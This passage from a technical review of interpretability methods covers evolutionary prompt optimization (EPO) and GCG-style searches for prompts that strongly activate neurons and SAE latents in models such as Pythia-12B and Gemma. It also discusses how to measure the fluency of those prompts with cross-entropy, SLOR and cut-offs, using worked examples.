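Thompson and colleagues replace each token in the prompt and measure the change in activation, a test they call causal token attribution. It takes 384 forward passes for a 12-token prompt. If the activation depends on one or two tokens, replacing them should lower it sharply, whereas if it comes from many small contributions, each replacement should lower it only a little.

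This test locates the cause of the activation but doesn't explain it. For a neuron in layer 3, the attributions showed that the last few tokens mattered most. These tokens included words like "nodal", "subsystem" and "depending", and list numbers such as "1:", and Thompson and colleagues couldn't find a pattern that covered them all. The test can also mislead. If a prompt contains "quite" ten times and the search uses the maximum activation, replacing one "quite" may change nothing, so repeated tokens have to be replaced together. Conversely, replacing a token like "shenan" may lower the activation sharply, which makes the token look like a real trigger.

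A single run of the search is weak evidence, so it helps to repeat it from other starting prompts. Cardoso and colleagues found that prompts optimized in parallel for the same latent often ended with very different scores. In the 60 runs on the layer 10 neuron, nearly every activation above 5 came from a phrase related to examples. That is much more convincing than one prompt with such a phrase, but 60 runs take more than three hours for one neuron.

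Tokens that recur across runs may still be an artefact, because the overlaps between features are fixed once the model is trained and can lead different runs to the same uninformative tokens. Stevinson and colleagues found similar patterns of overlap even across separately trained image classifiers.

The most direct test of a suspected pattern is to put it in a natural sentence, because degenerate prompts lead to wrong predictions about natural text. For "shenan", one could write ordinary sentences about shenanigans and see whether the repetition latent responds. Each sentence needs a control that differs only in the suspected pattern, since otherwise some other part of the sentence could be responsible for the response.

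A natural sentence used to test a pattern needn't activate the feature as strongly as the optimized prompt does. Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of Gemma 2 2B latents and their strongest dataset examples, and asked it to write sentences that would activate them. The sentences within the accepted fluency range reached an average activation ratio of only 0.45. A natural sentence that reaches half the corpus maximum is therefore reasonable support for a pattern, as long as its control stays well below that.

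### The case of "example f.ie."

One of the prompts for the layer 10 neuron reads "Created // any percentage omissions, example f.ie." It has an activation of 7.43 and a cross-entropy of 8.02 nats, which is far outside the range of ordinary text. Thompson and colleagues think the prompt probably exploits circuitry that responds to "example" and to "i.e."

On this reading, the prompt is evidence of two circuits whose signals add together. The neuron responds to "example" and "i.e." in separate prompts, and a neuron sums its inputs before applying its nonlinearity. Two circuits that each detect a way of introducing an example could therefore activate it more strongly together than either could alone. Other runs also found prompts that combined several such phrases, including "ie example, if" and "for EX'd example", so the combination is less likely to be an accident of one run.

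But the prompt could also be an artefact. Nobody writes "f.ie.", and the odd opening words may contribute to the activation through interference. Another prompt, "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of only 3.48 nats. The strange prompt's activation is only 0.09 higher than that of this almost ordinary phrase, which contains no "i.e.", so its high activation isn't evidence that the neuron adds two signals.

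Swapping tokens would show whether the opening words matter. To test whether the effects of "example" and "i.e." add, one could keep the opening fixed and measure the activation with "example", with "i.e.", with both, and with neither. If the activation is 1 with neither, 5 with "example" and 3 with "i.e.", two independent signals should give about 7 with both. A result near 5 would mean that "i.e." adds nothing once "example" is there. The prompt is good evidence that the neuron responds to phrases that introduce examples, though "so for example" already shows this more clearly. Without these measurements, the prompt is only weak evidence of two circuits.

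## Measuring the fluency of an optimized prompt

The "example f.ie." prompt counts as disfluent because Pythia-12B, the model that contains the neuron, assigns its tokens low probabilities. Another model would give a different score, and readers might disagree with both. Cross-entropy is a proxy for human judgements of fluency, so it matters which model computes it and which kinds of text it misjudges.

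### Which model computes the score

Thompson and colleagues and Cardoso and colleagues both measure fluency by self-perplexity, the prompt's perplexity under the model that contains the feature. The search already has to run this model on every candidate, and a full run also produces the next-token probabilities. But a neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B depends only on the layers up to its own, so a search for activation alone could stop there, while the probabilities need all 36 layers. The fluency penalty roughly triples the compute per candidate for that neuron, but adds almost nothing for a feature near the output. Any quirk in the model's own predictions directly distorts the score.

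A separate reference model can also score fluency during the search. Thompson and colleagues note that this works as long as both models use the same tokenizer. The search adds the gradients of the activation and the fluency penalty for each vocabulary entry, so an entry must stand for the same token in both models. Models from one family usually meet this condition. Every candidate has to go through both models, so if the reference model has five times as many parameters, a run takes about six times as long. The reference model's scores also don't reflect what the studied model has learned, so it may give a good score to text that is quite foreign to the studied model.

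The search could still use a scorer with a different tokenizer in the exact tests if it converted each candidate to text first. The gradient would then cover only the activation, so fewer of the shortlisted tokens would be fluent.

The third arrangement is to score the finished prompts after the search. Any language model can do this with one forward pass per prompt. But scoring at this stage can only reject prompts, and sometimes it rejects all of them. In the short-story task of Graham and colleagues, none of GCG's outputs had an acceptable cross-entropy. Scoring the text rather than the original tokens also misses split words, such as "ex" followed by "ample", because the scoring model will probably read them as the single token "example".

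### The case against self-perplexity, and for it

Self-perplexity can be misleading because the same network produces both the activation and the fluency score. Features in the middle of a model help it predict the next token, so an active feature makes some next tokens more probable. If the search then chooses one of those tokens, the feature's activation lowers the cross-entropy. The search can therefore improve both the activation and the fluency score without making the text more natural.

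For example, a latent that responds to repeated tokens probably helps the model predict that a repetition will continue, so the text that activates it is also easy for the model to predict. Switching to a reference model to measure fluency wouldn't help much here, since any competent language model learns to continue repetitions.

A better reason to use a reference model is that the model being studied may have associations that other models lack. The "hmm" latent in Gemma 1 2B raises the probability of "unwarran" as the next token. Wherever this latent is active, Gemma gives the fragment a higher probability than another model would, so a self-perplexity penalty may be too small to exclude it, while a reference model would penalize it heavily. Neither Thompson and colleagues nor Cardoso and colleagues measured the size of this effect.

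The argument for self-perplexity is that it measures how ordinary a text is for the model under study. For example, a sentence from a legal contract would be fluent according to a large general model, but it would have high self-perplexity for the small network that Poerner and colleagues trained on image captions. That network's training data contained nothing like it, so its neurons may respond to the sentence in ways unrelated to their normal function.

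Thompson and colleagues report that larger scoring models gave prompts that were easier for people to understand. They give no measurement of this, and the experiments in their paper use Pythia-12B to score its own prompts. The observation is plausible, but the improvement could come from the larger model predicting text better or from its being a different network from the one with the feature. Comparing a larger scorer with a different scorer of the same size as the model with the feature would separate these explanations.

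Scoring the finished prompts with both the model used in the search and a reference model would be a compromise that takes little compute. Models differ in how well they predict text, so each score should be compared with that model's average on ordinary text of the same length. Suppose a 12-token prompt has a cross-entropy of 3.2 nats in Pythia-12B, where ordinary text of that length averages 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. The prompt is about half a standard deviation more predictable than usual. If the same prompt has a cross-entropy of 6.3 nats in a reference model with an average of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 1.0, it is three standard deviations less predictable than usual for that model. A gap like that suggests that the search has exploited a quirk of Pythia-12B.

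### Where perplexity misjudges text

Some errors in measuring fluency occur whichever model computes the score. The best known is caused by repetition, since a word repeated 12 times can have a cross-entropy far below that of normal text. Graham and colleagues add that cross-entropy favours generic sentences. In both cases, the search improves its fluency score by making the text more predictable than human writing usually is.

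Cardoso and colleagues' algorithm has an option that removes this incentive. The user sets a threshold τ, and the penalty applies only to the excess above it:

penalty = λ · max(0, CE − τ)

λ is the fluency weight, which sets how much activation the search gives up to lower cross-entropy by one nat. With τ = 3.7, a repetitive prompt at 1.5 nats and an average passage at 3.7 nats both have a penalty of zero. The repetitive prompt's lower cross-entropy therefore gives it no advantage, but the penalty doesn't discourage repetition either.

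Cross-entropy is a mean over tokens, so very predictable tokens can offset a very unlikely one. Suppose a 12-token prompt has 11 tokens at 2.5 nats each and a glitch token at 17 nats. The average is (27.5 + 17)/12 ≈ 3.7 nats, the same as ordinary text. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), a paper on generating natural text from a language model, makes the same point about grammar, noting that a natural sentence doesn't compensate for an error in its first half with especially predictable words in its second. Recording the highest single-token value along with the average would expose the glitch token.

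**Short texts.** A model predicts the first tokens of a text with almost no context, so their loss is usually high, and they make up a larger share of a short text. Suppose the first token of a passage has a loss of 9 nats, the second 6, and every later token 3. The average loss is 3.75 nats over 12 tokens, 3.25 over 36 and 3.09 over 100, though the writing is equally good throughout. A limit based on 12-token slices, like Thompson and colleagues', is therefore too loose for longer prompts.

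When researchers ran EPO on the chat version of Gemma 1 2B, the prompts kept starting with word fragments such as "increa", "secon" and "maneu". The model concentrated its probability on such unusual tokens right after the marker that opens every text, so the fluency penalty favored them even when the search had stopped using the model's predictions to propose replacements. After the researchers put Gemma's usual user-turn prefix before every prompt, the first tokens made sense but weren't diverse.

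Jones and colleagues avoided the problem in ARCA by leaving the first token out of the fluency term. This removes the reward for an odd opening, but it also lets the search put any token there without a direct penalty. The only remaining constraint is how that token affects the predictability of the words that follow.

A language model gives "Tuvalu" a lower probability than "France" in almost any sentence, so a sentence about Tuvalu scores as less fluent than the same sentence about France. When a feature responds to rare names or technical terms, the fluency penalty pushes the search away from the words that would identify the feature.

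### Why the most probable text is not typical

Lower cross-entropy does not always mean better text, as a biased coin shows. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and we toss it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with an average cross-entropy of 0.36 nats per toss, but its probability is only about 3 in 10¹⁶, so in practice nobody will ever see it. Any particular sequence with 70 heads and 30 tails is far less probable, at 0.61 nats per toss, but there are so many sequences with roughly this mix that nearly all real results are among them. Information theorists call these sequences the typical set.

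Minimizing cross-entropy pushes a search toward the most predictable text, whereas people regularly use mildly surprising words. According to *Locally Typical Sampling*, speakers avoid words that carry very little or very much information because they want to be efficient without being misunderstood.

The paper turns this into a condition on each word. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) restates the condition as requiring a word's information content, −ln p, to be close to the entropy of the model's prediction at that point, which is the average information content under that prediction. A surprising word is therefore normal where the entropy is high but suspicious where it is near zero.

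A search could penalize the distance between the two numbers instead of cross-entropy itself. This would catch the glitch token in the averaging example, but probably not repetition. After a word has occurred several times in a row, the model assigns a high probability to it occurring again, so both the entropy and the information content of the next repeat are low. A search can guard against repetition better by penalizing the prompt's average for being either above or below that of ordinary text.

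### Correcting for word frequency

The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) addresses the problem of rare words. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, took it from research on how acceptable people find sentences, and proposed it as a measure of fluency for computer-generated text. It is

SLOR(S) = (1/|S|) · (ln p_M(S) − ln p_u(S))

where |S| is the number of tokens, p_M(S) is the probability that the language model gives the sentence, and p_u(S) is the product of the tokens' overall frequencies, regardless of context. The first term, divided by length, is the negative cross-entropy. Subtracting the second gives each token credit for being rare in general, so that only tokens that are rare for their position lower the score. Higher SLOR means more fluent text.

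Kann and colleagues illustrate this with "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". Suppose the five shared words have a total log-probability of −12 in context and −26 on their own. Suppose also that "France" has a probability of 1 in 100 in context and 1 in 10,000 on its own, and that "Tuvalu" has 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. The last two rows use assumed values for a shuffled version of the first sentence and for "citizen" repeated six times.

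| Text | ln p_M | ln p_u | Cross-entropy | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is a citizen of France | −16.6 | −35.2 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| He is a citizen of Tuvalu | −23.5 | −42.1 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| The France sentence, shuffled | −45.0 | −35.2 | 7.5 | −1.6 |
| "citizen" six times | −17.1 | −57.0 | 2.9 | 6.7 |

Cross-entropy ranks the Tuvalu sentence well below the France sentence. SLOR gives them the same score, because the context makes each name 100 times as probable as it is in general. Both measures put the shuffled sentence last.

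The repeated word shows the problem with maximizing SLOR in a search. SLOR scores it more than twice as high as either sentence, because "citizen" is a fairly rare word to which the model assigns a high probability after seeing it repeated. SLOR would also favor glitch tokens. If a token's overall frequency is 1 in 10¹⁰ and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 10⁸ in some context, SLOR credits it as much as "France". A search that maximized SLOR would therefore need a ban on glitch tokens and a separate check for repetition. SLOR is safer as a score for finished prompts, because the search has not optimized them for it.

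The frequency term is easy to compute during a search, because it is a fixed number for each token and needs no gradient estimate. Getting the frequencies is harder, because developers often don't publish their training data. Kann and colleagues counted them in the corpus they had trained their model on, but for other models the counts may have to come from a different corpus.

It's also unclear how strong the correction should be. *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* (Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues, 2024) tested SLOR on two model families, Pythia and OPT, and found that it overcorrects for both frequency and length. Larger models needed less correction for frequency because they were better at predicting rare words in context, though all still needed a significant amount. For Pythia-12B, then, the best score probably lies between plain cross-entropy and SLOR.

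### Cut-offs in use

Thompson and colleagues set an upper limit of 6 nats, about two standard deviations above the average of their 12-token slices. Graham and colleagues use a range of 3 to 9 nats, which corresponds to perplexities of about 20 to 8,100. The lower end of that range excludes repetition, which Thompson and colleagues' upper limit allows.

The upper limits differ widely. One of the prompts for the layer 12 neuron in Pythia-12B, "WESTINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un", has a perplexity of about 5,900, or 8.7 nats. It exceeds Thompson and colleagues' limit but would pass a limit of 9 nats, as would "Example f.ie.", at 8.02 nats. These scores come from Pythia-12B, and Graham and colleagues studied other models, so the comparison is approximate. But 9 nats is a loose limit even for short prompts, and Graham and colleagues' texts range from 10 to 100 tokens.

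The upper limit matters because Graham and colleagues report each method's strongest output within the range. Stronger prompts tend to be less fluent, so the reported prompts tend to be near the limit, and a method can look good by producing text that is barely acceptable.

In the short-story task, the filter let through very different shares of each method's outputs:

| Source of the sentences | Outputs | Within 3–9 nats | Share |
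|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67 | 67 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 2,765 | 2,639 | 95% |
| EPO-Assist | 2,112 | 1,597 | 76% |
| EPO | 940 | 374 | 40% |

The filter accepts all the human sentences and removes most of EPO's. It also lowers EPO's average shift in the model's preference towards the target word from 2.40 logits to 1.80, while GPT-4o's average hardly changes (2.39 to 2.41).

A cross-entropy cut-off can even reverse a ranking. Graham and colleagues ran EPO-Assist with two helper models and a limit of 9 nats. GPT-4o produced a larger average shift than GPT-4o-mini (2.18 logits against 1.71), but its average cross-entropy was 8.46 nats, close to the limit, against 5.38 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini favored fluency, so more of its sentences passed the filter, and among the sentences that passed, it beat GPT-4o 60% of the time. Its advantage would probably have been greater with a limit of 6 nats.

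### Agreement with human ratings

Graham and colleagues checked cross-entropy against human ratings of fluency on sentences from the short-story task. Five annotators rated all 80 sentences, 20 each from EPO, EPO-Assist, EPO-Inpainting and GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 ("completely unnatural") to 5 ("perfectly natural"). It is unclear why the sample includes EPO-Inpainting, a variant in which a second model rewrites the less important tokens, since the main results for this task omit it.

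The annotators' average ratings were very reliable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. The rank correlation between these averages and negative cross-entropy was 0.94. Graham and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy is a good proxy for fluency in their setting.

This is far higher than earlier results. Kann and colleagues compared several scores with human ratings, from 1 to 3, of 2,955 shortened sentences and passages produced by four automatic systems. For the language models, they trained small recurrent networks on news text, one on whole words and another on word pieces.

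| Score | Correlation with ratings (words) | Correlation with ratings (word pieces) |
|---|---|---|
| SLOR | 0.454 | 0.437 |
| Negative cross-entropy | 0.403 | 0.413 |
| Perplexity | 0.325 | 0.344 |

Perplexity did worse than cross-entropy, although both rank the sentences identically. The correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and a few very improbable sentences have enormous perplexities that worsen the fit. Cross-entropy is the better unit for averages and comparisons. SLOR's advantage over cross-entropy was about half as large with word pieces as with whole words. Current models also use word pieces, so SLOR would probably help less with them than the word-based results suggest.

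Other studies also report weaknesses in SLOR. *BLEU Neighbors* (2020) describes the word-piece version's correlation with human judgement as moderate and notes that a probable sentence can still make little sense to a person. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports that SLOR performed poorly with its models, although earlier work had found it the best predictor. Measuring a text's word overlap with reference versions isn't a reliable alternative, because according to *Unsupervised Approach to Evaluate Sentence-Level Fluency* (2023), such measures often correlate weakly with human judgements too.

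Better language models may explain part of the difference, since these studies mostly used much weaker ones. Noisier ratings may also contribute, because Kann and colleagues' raters agreed only modestly (a weighted kappa of 0.337, where 1 is perfect agreement).

But the design of Graham and colleagues' check also favours a high correlation. The four methods differ greatly in fluency, and pooling their sentences mixes differences between methods with differences within each one. If the ratings and cross-entropy both ranked the methods in the same order without any overlap, with EPO as the least fluent, but were unrelated within each method, the expected rank correlation over all 80 sentences would still be 1 − (20² − 1)/(80² − 1), or about 0.94.

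The real methods almost certainly overlap, so the true figure probably includes some agreement within methods. That agreement can be much smaller than the agreement across all methods. Kann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.403 for word-based cross-entropy across all four systems, but only 0.128 to 0.342 within single systems.

The check therefore supports using cross-entropy to separate broken text from readable text, at least for sentences inside a story. It's weak evidence that a prompt at 4.0 nats reads better than one at 4.5, and it doesn't cover the standalone prompts that searches produce for SAE latents. Measuring the correlation separately for each method, on standalone prompts, would show how small a difference in cross-entropy still predicts a difference in readability.

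## Evolutionary prompt optimization

A fluency penalty keeps a search away from gibberish only if its weight suits the feature, and the best weight varies widely between features. Earlier methods with such a penalty, including ARCA, used one weight per run. EPO, which Thompson and colleagues published in January 2024, searches under several weights at once, so users can compare the resulting prompts and choose one.

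### The objective

For a prompt t of n tokens and a fluency weight λ, EPO maximizes

L_λ(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σᵢ H(m(t≤ᵢ), tᵢ₊₁)

Here f(t) is the feature's activation and m(t≤ᵢ) is the model's prediction after the first i tokens. H is the cross-entropy of the token that actually follows. The sum runs from i = 0 to n − 1, so it includes the prompt's first token, and the objective is simply

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ · CE(t)

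With λ = 2, a swap that lowers the cross-entropy by 0.5 nats improves the score as long as it lowers the activation by less than 1.

The right range of weights depends on the feature's scale. Thompson and colleagues chose their weights for targets on roughly the same scale as cross-entropy, such as neurons with activations below about 10. If an SAE latent reaches 200, then even at λ = 10, lowering a prompt's cross-entropy by 3 nats offsets a loss of only 30 units of activation, so the search would favour activation over fluency at every weight in their range. Such a latent needs larger weights or a rescaled activation.

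Graham and colleagues print the objective with a sign error, as −f(t) + (λ/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token. Since the mean of ln pᵢ is the negative of the cross-entropy, this equals −f(t) − λ · CE(t). Minimizing it would favor improbable text, and maximizing it would favor text that leaves the feature inactive. With a minus sign before the sum, it becomes −f(t) + λ · CE(t), and minimizing that is equivalent to maximizing Thompson and colleagues' objective. The error is probably only in the printed formula, because about 90% of their EPO prompts for SAE latents fell within their fluency range, a far larger share than with GCG.

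### The algorithm

EPO keeps a population of M prompts. Each place in the population has its own fluency weight, from λ₁ to λ_M. A run goes as follows:

1. Start with M prompts of n tokens each, either random or supplied by the user.
2. Make r children of each prompt with GCG's one-token swaps. At each position, the shortlist of k tokens comes from the gradient of the full objective, including the penalty.
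3. Run the model on all M × r children to get their activations and cross-entropies.
4. For each weight, select the child with the highest score. The same child can fill several places.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds. At regular intervals, restart the population from a single surviving prompt.

The prompts keep the same length throughout, though Thompson and colleagues note that the algorithm doesn't require this. The first tokens usually have the highest cross-entropy, so a fixed length helps with fluency by preventing the search from lowering the average just by adding predictable words at the end.

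Because the gradient includes the penalty, a prompt's penalty weight λ affects which replacements the search tries. The shortlist consists mostly of tokens that should raise the activation when λ = 0.1, but favours tokens that should make the text more predictable when λ = 10.

Step 4 compares every child under every weight, whichever prompt it came from. A useful swap found while improving a fluent prompt is therefore immediately available to the places that favour activation. Thompson and colleagues also tried giving each place a different child, which performed substantially worse.

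As described, the pool in step 4 contains the children but not their parents. A parent that is better than all the children is therefore lost, so users should record the best prompts from the whole run. That record gives the Pareto frontier, which consists of the prompts for which no other prompt found is both more fluent and more activating.

GCG is the special case with M = 1 and λ = 0. There is then only one prompt, its score is its activation, and each round replaces it with its most strongly activating child. A restart has no effect, because there are no other prompts to remove.

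### One selection round by hand

In an example with invented numbers, a population has two places. Prompt P holds the place with weight 0.5, prompt Q holds the place with weight 2, and each prompt has two children.

| Child | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | −8.0 |
| P2 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | −3.0 |
| Q1 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 2.9 | −3.4 |
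| Q2 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 1.2 | −4.2 |

P2 has the highest score in both columns, so it fills both places. If each child could fill only one place, Q1 would fill the place with λ = 2, with a lower score. P1 has the highest activation but would be selected only at a weight below one third.

The two copies of P2 will have different gradients in the next round, because the gradient depends on the weight, so the search will try different replacements for each. Q has no descendants left in the population. With a weight of 3 instead of 2, Q1 would have survived, because it would have scored −7.6 and P2 −8.0.

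Over many rounds, this kind of selection can fill the population with descendants of one prompt. Cardoso and colleagues report that EPO quickly converges on minor variations of a single prompt, and give this as a reason it found weaker activations than other methods in their benchmark. They didn't test this explanation separately.

### Restarts

Thompson and colleagues found that EPO and GCG often got stuck, so they added restarts. Every 30 rounds, the algorithm draws a random weight between 0.667 and 6, keeps the prompt that scores best at that weight, and removes the other seven. The frontier is much worse at first because only one prompt is left, but within 10 rounds it is typically substantially better at every level of fluency.

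Removing prompts may help the search explore because the survivor is usually one of the more fluent prompts, since a weight drawn from this range is above 1 about 94% of the time. The places with small weights, which may have been refining jumbled text, then restart from something more readable and can reach a high activation by a different route. Thompson and colleagues left a detailed study of their design choices to later work, so it isn't clear how much the restarts contribute.

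### Settings and compute

Thompson and colleagues used the following settings for Pythia-12B:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Rounds (T) | 300 |
| Population (M) | 8 prompts |
| Children per prompt (r) | 32 |
| Shortlist at each position (k) | 512 tokens |
| Fluency weights (λ) | 0.10, 0.19, 0.37, 0.72, 1.39, 2.68, 5.18, 10 |
| Rounds between restarts | 30 |
| Prompt length | 12 tokens, random at the start |

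The weights are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so each is about 1.9 times the one before. This covers a hundredfold range with only eight prompts, which is useful when the right weight could be anywhere in that range.

A run evaluates 300 × 8 × 32 = 76,800 child prompts, each with a forward pass, and computes 300 × 8 = 2,400 gradients. It takes 200 seconds on one RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory, or about two thirds of a second per round.

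These settings favour variety over quick convergence. Thompson and colleagues warn that EPO doesn't produce fluent prompts when the settings are poor, but they didn't systematically search for the best settings. The frontier keeps moving outwards during a run, and much of the later progress is at low cross-entropy, so stopping early would affect the fluent prompts most.

Later benchmarks used different budgets. Graham and colleagues also kept 8 prompts, but started them as random 36-token excerpts of web text. They ran the search three times per latent, with 150 rounds per run. A round took 1.05 seconds on Gemma 2 2B with the same type of GPU, so three runs take about eight minutes. Cardoso and colleagues gave EPO 50 rounds with 6 prompts and 32 candidates per prompt, for a total of 9,600 candidates, an eighth of Thompson and colleagues' number.

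The comparison between EPO and GCG also depends on the search budget. Graham and colleagues ran GCG as EPO with a population of one. If each prompt had the same number of children under both methods, GCG tested only an eighth as many candidates per round. This may be why EPO reached a higher average activation ratio (3.33 against 2.18, before any fluency filter), even though GCG has no fluency penalty. Cardoso and colleagues instead ran GCG on six independent prompts, with as many total candidates as EPO, and GCG found the stronger activation for 63% of their 486 latents.

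### Maximizing the probability of a token

Thompson and colleagues first tried EPO on the difference between a target token's logit and that of its strongest competitor, with the target word banned from the prompt. A positive difference means the target is the most likely next token. They ran EPO twice for each target, and the table shows some of the prompts on the resulting frontiers.

| Target | Logit difference | Perplexity | Prompt |
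|---|---|---|---|
| dog | −1.58 | 72 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a |
| dog | 0.97 | 91 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your |
| dog | 3.59 | 341 | canine not running and shown by 1. >The |
| AI | −6.66 | 46 | SIIS-A/B as opposed to the one that |
| AI | 2.85 | 128 | understand Mori's code. It's data, everything an |
| AI | 3.77 | 1,059 | weaving Chloe Glor's code. It's data; everything an |
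| grand | −2.22 | 47 | Community Center and Northwinds ISD, speaks during the |
| grand | 3.48 | 115 | Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its |
| grand | 4.87 | 1,481 | Care Store of Broad Fair Holdings Kona, speaks during its |

Some of the prompts are easy to explain. A person speaking at a shop "during its" is probably speaking at its grand opening, and "an" is the right article before "AI". In the "dog" prompts, replacing "a" with "your" raises the logit difference by 2.55, which takes "dog" from about a fifth as likely as the leading token to 2.6 times as likely as its closest competitor. The swap adds only 0.23 nats of cross-entropy, so the search would accept it even with a large fluency weight.

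For "grand", the weight λ also determines which prompt on the frontier scores best. If we score all the prompts that Thompson and colleagues list for this target, the "Care Store" prompt is best at the two smallest weights, and the "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona" prompt is best at three weights, from 1.39 to 5.18. At λ = 10, the "Community Center" prompt is best. It is more fluent but doesn't make "grand" the most likely next token, so the largest weights can select prompts that fail at the task.

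Several neighbouring prompts on the frontiers differ by only one or two tokens. For "dog", the prompts form two groups, one starting with "animaux" (French for "animals") and the other with "canine", which probably come from the two separate runs. A frontier of seven prompts may therefore contain only two independent answers.

### Adapting the search to SAE latents

Thompson and colleagues didn't apply EPO to SAE latents but called it a very valuable next step. Between May and October 2024, a group of interpretability researchers applied EPO to SAE latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. Graham and colleagues (2025) list the first application of such techniques to SAE latents among their contributions, but the 2024 work preceded theirs. Cardoso and colleagues credit the 2024 work, though they say it used Gemma 2 2B.

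The group began with Thompson and colleagues' code and a GPT-2 latent that seemed to respond to text about legalization. The first attempt produced a mostly readable prompt that activated the latent more strongly than any dataset example that the group had found. Those examples were fairly easy to beat, because the group had searched only about 3 million tokens, whereas Thompson and colleagues had searched 500 million.

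For Gemma, the group wrote a new version of EPO, which found the "quite" and "shenan" prompts. Its score was the dot product with the latent's decoder direction, without the SAE's bias and scaling. This put all the latents on the same scale, so the group could use one set of fluency weights, from 1 to 20, for all of them. The scores aren't comparable with the activations on Neuronpedia.

The new version also changed how the search creates children:

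- **Sampling from the model's predictions.** The search still shortlists tokens by gradient, but it samples from the shortlist according to the model's next-token probabilities instead of uniformly. It does this at a random temperature between 0 and 2. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely token, while at 2 it often picks less likely ones.
- **Ignoring the gradient.** With a probability of 20%, the search drops the shortlist and samples from the model's predictions alone.
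- **Resampling extra tokens.** Besides the one token that always changes, every other token has a chance of 1.5 divided by the prompt length of changing too. In a 20-token prompt, this changes about 1.4 more tokens on average.
- **Swapping positions.** With a probability of 10%, the search also moves a token from one position to another.

Sampling from the predictions makes a new token fit the words before it, though not necessarily those after it. The extra changes allow edits that one swap can't make, such as replacing both halves of a two-token word.

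Each run used 8 prompts of 20 tokens and tried 128 candidates for each prompt in each of 750 rounds, for a total of 768,000 candidates. That is ten times as many as in Thompson and colleagues' runs. A run took about five minutes on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning.

The group reported results for every latent it chose to try, along with prompts for 400 random ones, so readers can see the failures too. Most prompts matched what the dataset examples suggested, but some led the group to correct its interpretation. One latent had seemed to respond to statements that something is prohibited, but its optimized prompts were mostly about meetings. Another, which the group had labelled as a warning about explicit material, seemed to depend only on the few tokens just before it activated. Increasing the fluency weight easily made the rest of the prompt more readable, but those words revealed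 little about the latent.

### Maximizing two latents at once

The same group also looked for prompts that activate two latents on the same token. Such a search needs a single score that combines both activations. The group tried the sum, the minimum and the maximum before settling on the L0.1 norm. For two non-negative activations a and b, this is

(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

The next table compares these scores for three invented pairs of activations. We divide the norm by 1,024 to make the last column easier to read. This doesn't change the ranking.

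| Activations | Sum | Maximum | Minimum | L0.1 norm ÷ 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 and 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.01 |

The sum is the same for all three pairs, and the maximum is highest for the pair with an inactive latent. The minimum ranks the pairs correctly, but its gradient depends only on the weaker latent, so it doesn't show whether a swap would reduce the stronger one's activation. The L0.1 norm is also higher for balanced pairs, and its gradient depends on both latents.

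Before taking the norm, the group added a constant to each activation, then set any negative results to zero. The constant gives a slightly negative activation a gradient, so the search can still improve it. Setting negative results to zero stops one very negative activation from ruling out an otherwise promising prompt.

The group tested this on GPT-2 latents for legalization and for Wonder Woman. The search found prompts that activated both strongly, though neither latent reached its maximum. The group could only get EPO to do this with a very small fluency weight, not a reasonable one. They also spent a few minutes trying to write such a prompt by hand, without success. In "Latest: Wonder Woman campaigns for cannabis. If cannabis was legalized Wonder-weed", the legalization latent activates on "weed" and the Wonder Woman latent on "Wonder-", but no token activates both.

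Cardoso and colleagues used the L0.1 norm with their own algorithm to search for text that activates pairs of latents in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. Some pairs failed, and they explain that two latents that each respond to a few particular tokens may be mutually exclusive, because one position can't hold two different tokens. They had more success when one latent was local and the other responded to a wide context. For a latent that responds to "bit" and "little" and one that responds to the Marvel films, the search found "nearby Avenger/avenulla Rd Avengers is bits".

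The clearest example pairs two latents that both respond to wide contexts, one to the Marvel films and the other to magnets. The optimized prompt contains "Stark magnet", which refers to both magnets and Tony Stark, the hero of the Iron Man films. The rest of the prompt, "times aanki" and "first unveiled as the", isn't fluent.

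## Local optima and the edits that escape them

A search that replaces one token at a time stops improving once no single replacement raises the score. The prompt is then a local optimum, although much better prompts may be only two or three replacements away. EPO addresses this with restarts. Later methods change many tokens at once or start from better text.

### Why single swaps get stuck

Thompson and colleagues illustrate the problem using a two-token word. Suppose a latent responds to saxophones, and the prompt contains "She plays the accordion". Suppose also the tokenizer splits "accordion" into "accord" and "ion", and "saxophone" into "sax" and "ophone". The table gives invented values for each combination of these tokens.

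| Word in the prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accordion | 2.0 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 1.65 |
| saxion | 2.5 | 5.0 | −2.5 | 2.00 |
| accordophone | 1.8 | 5.2 | −3.4 | 1.28 |
| saxophone | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 5.65 |

At λ = 1, either swap alone lowers the score, so the search leaves the word as it is, although changing both tokens would raise the score by 4. At λ = 0.1, "saxion" scores higher than "accordion", and the next round can change it to "saxophone". EPO compares every child under every weight, so the saxophone prompt would then also take the λ = 1 place. This is one advantage of searching under several weights, but it depends on the half-changed word raising the activation. If "saxion" had an activation of 1.9, it would score lower than "accordion" under every weight.

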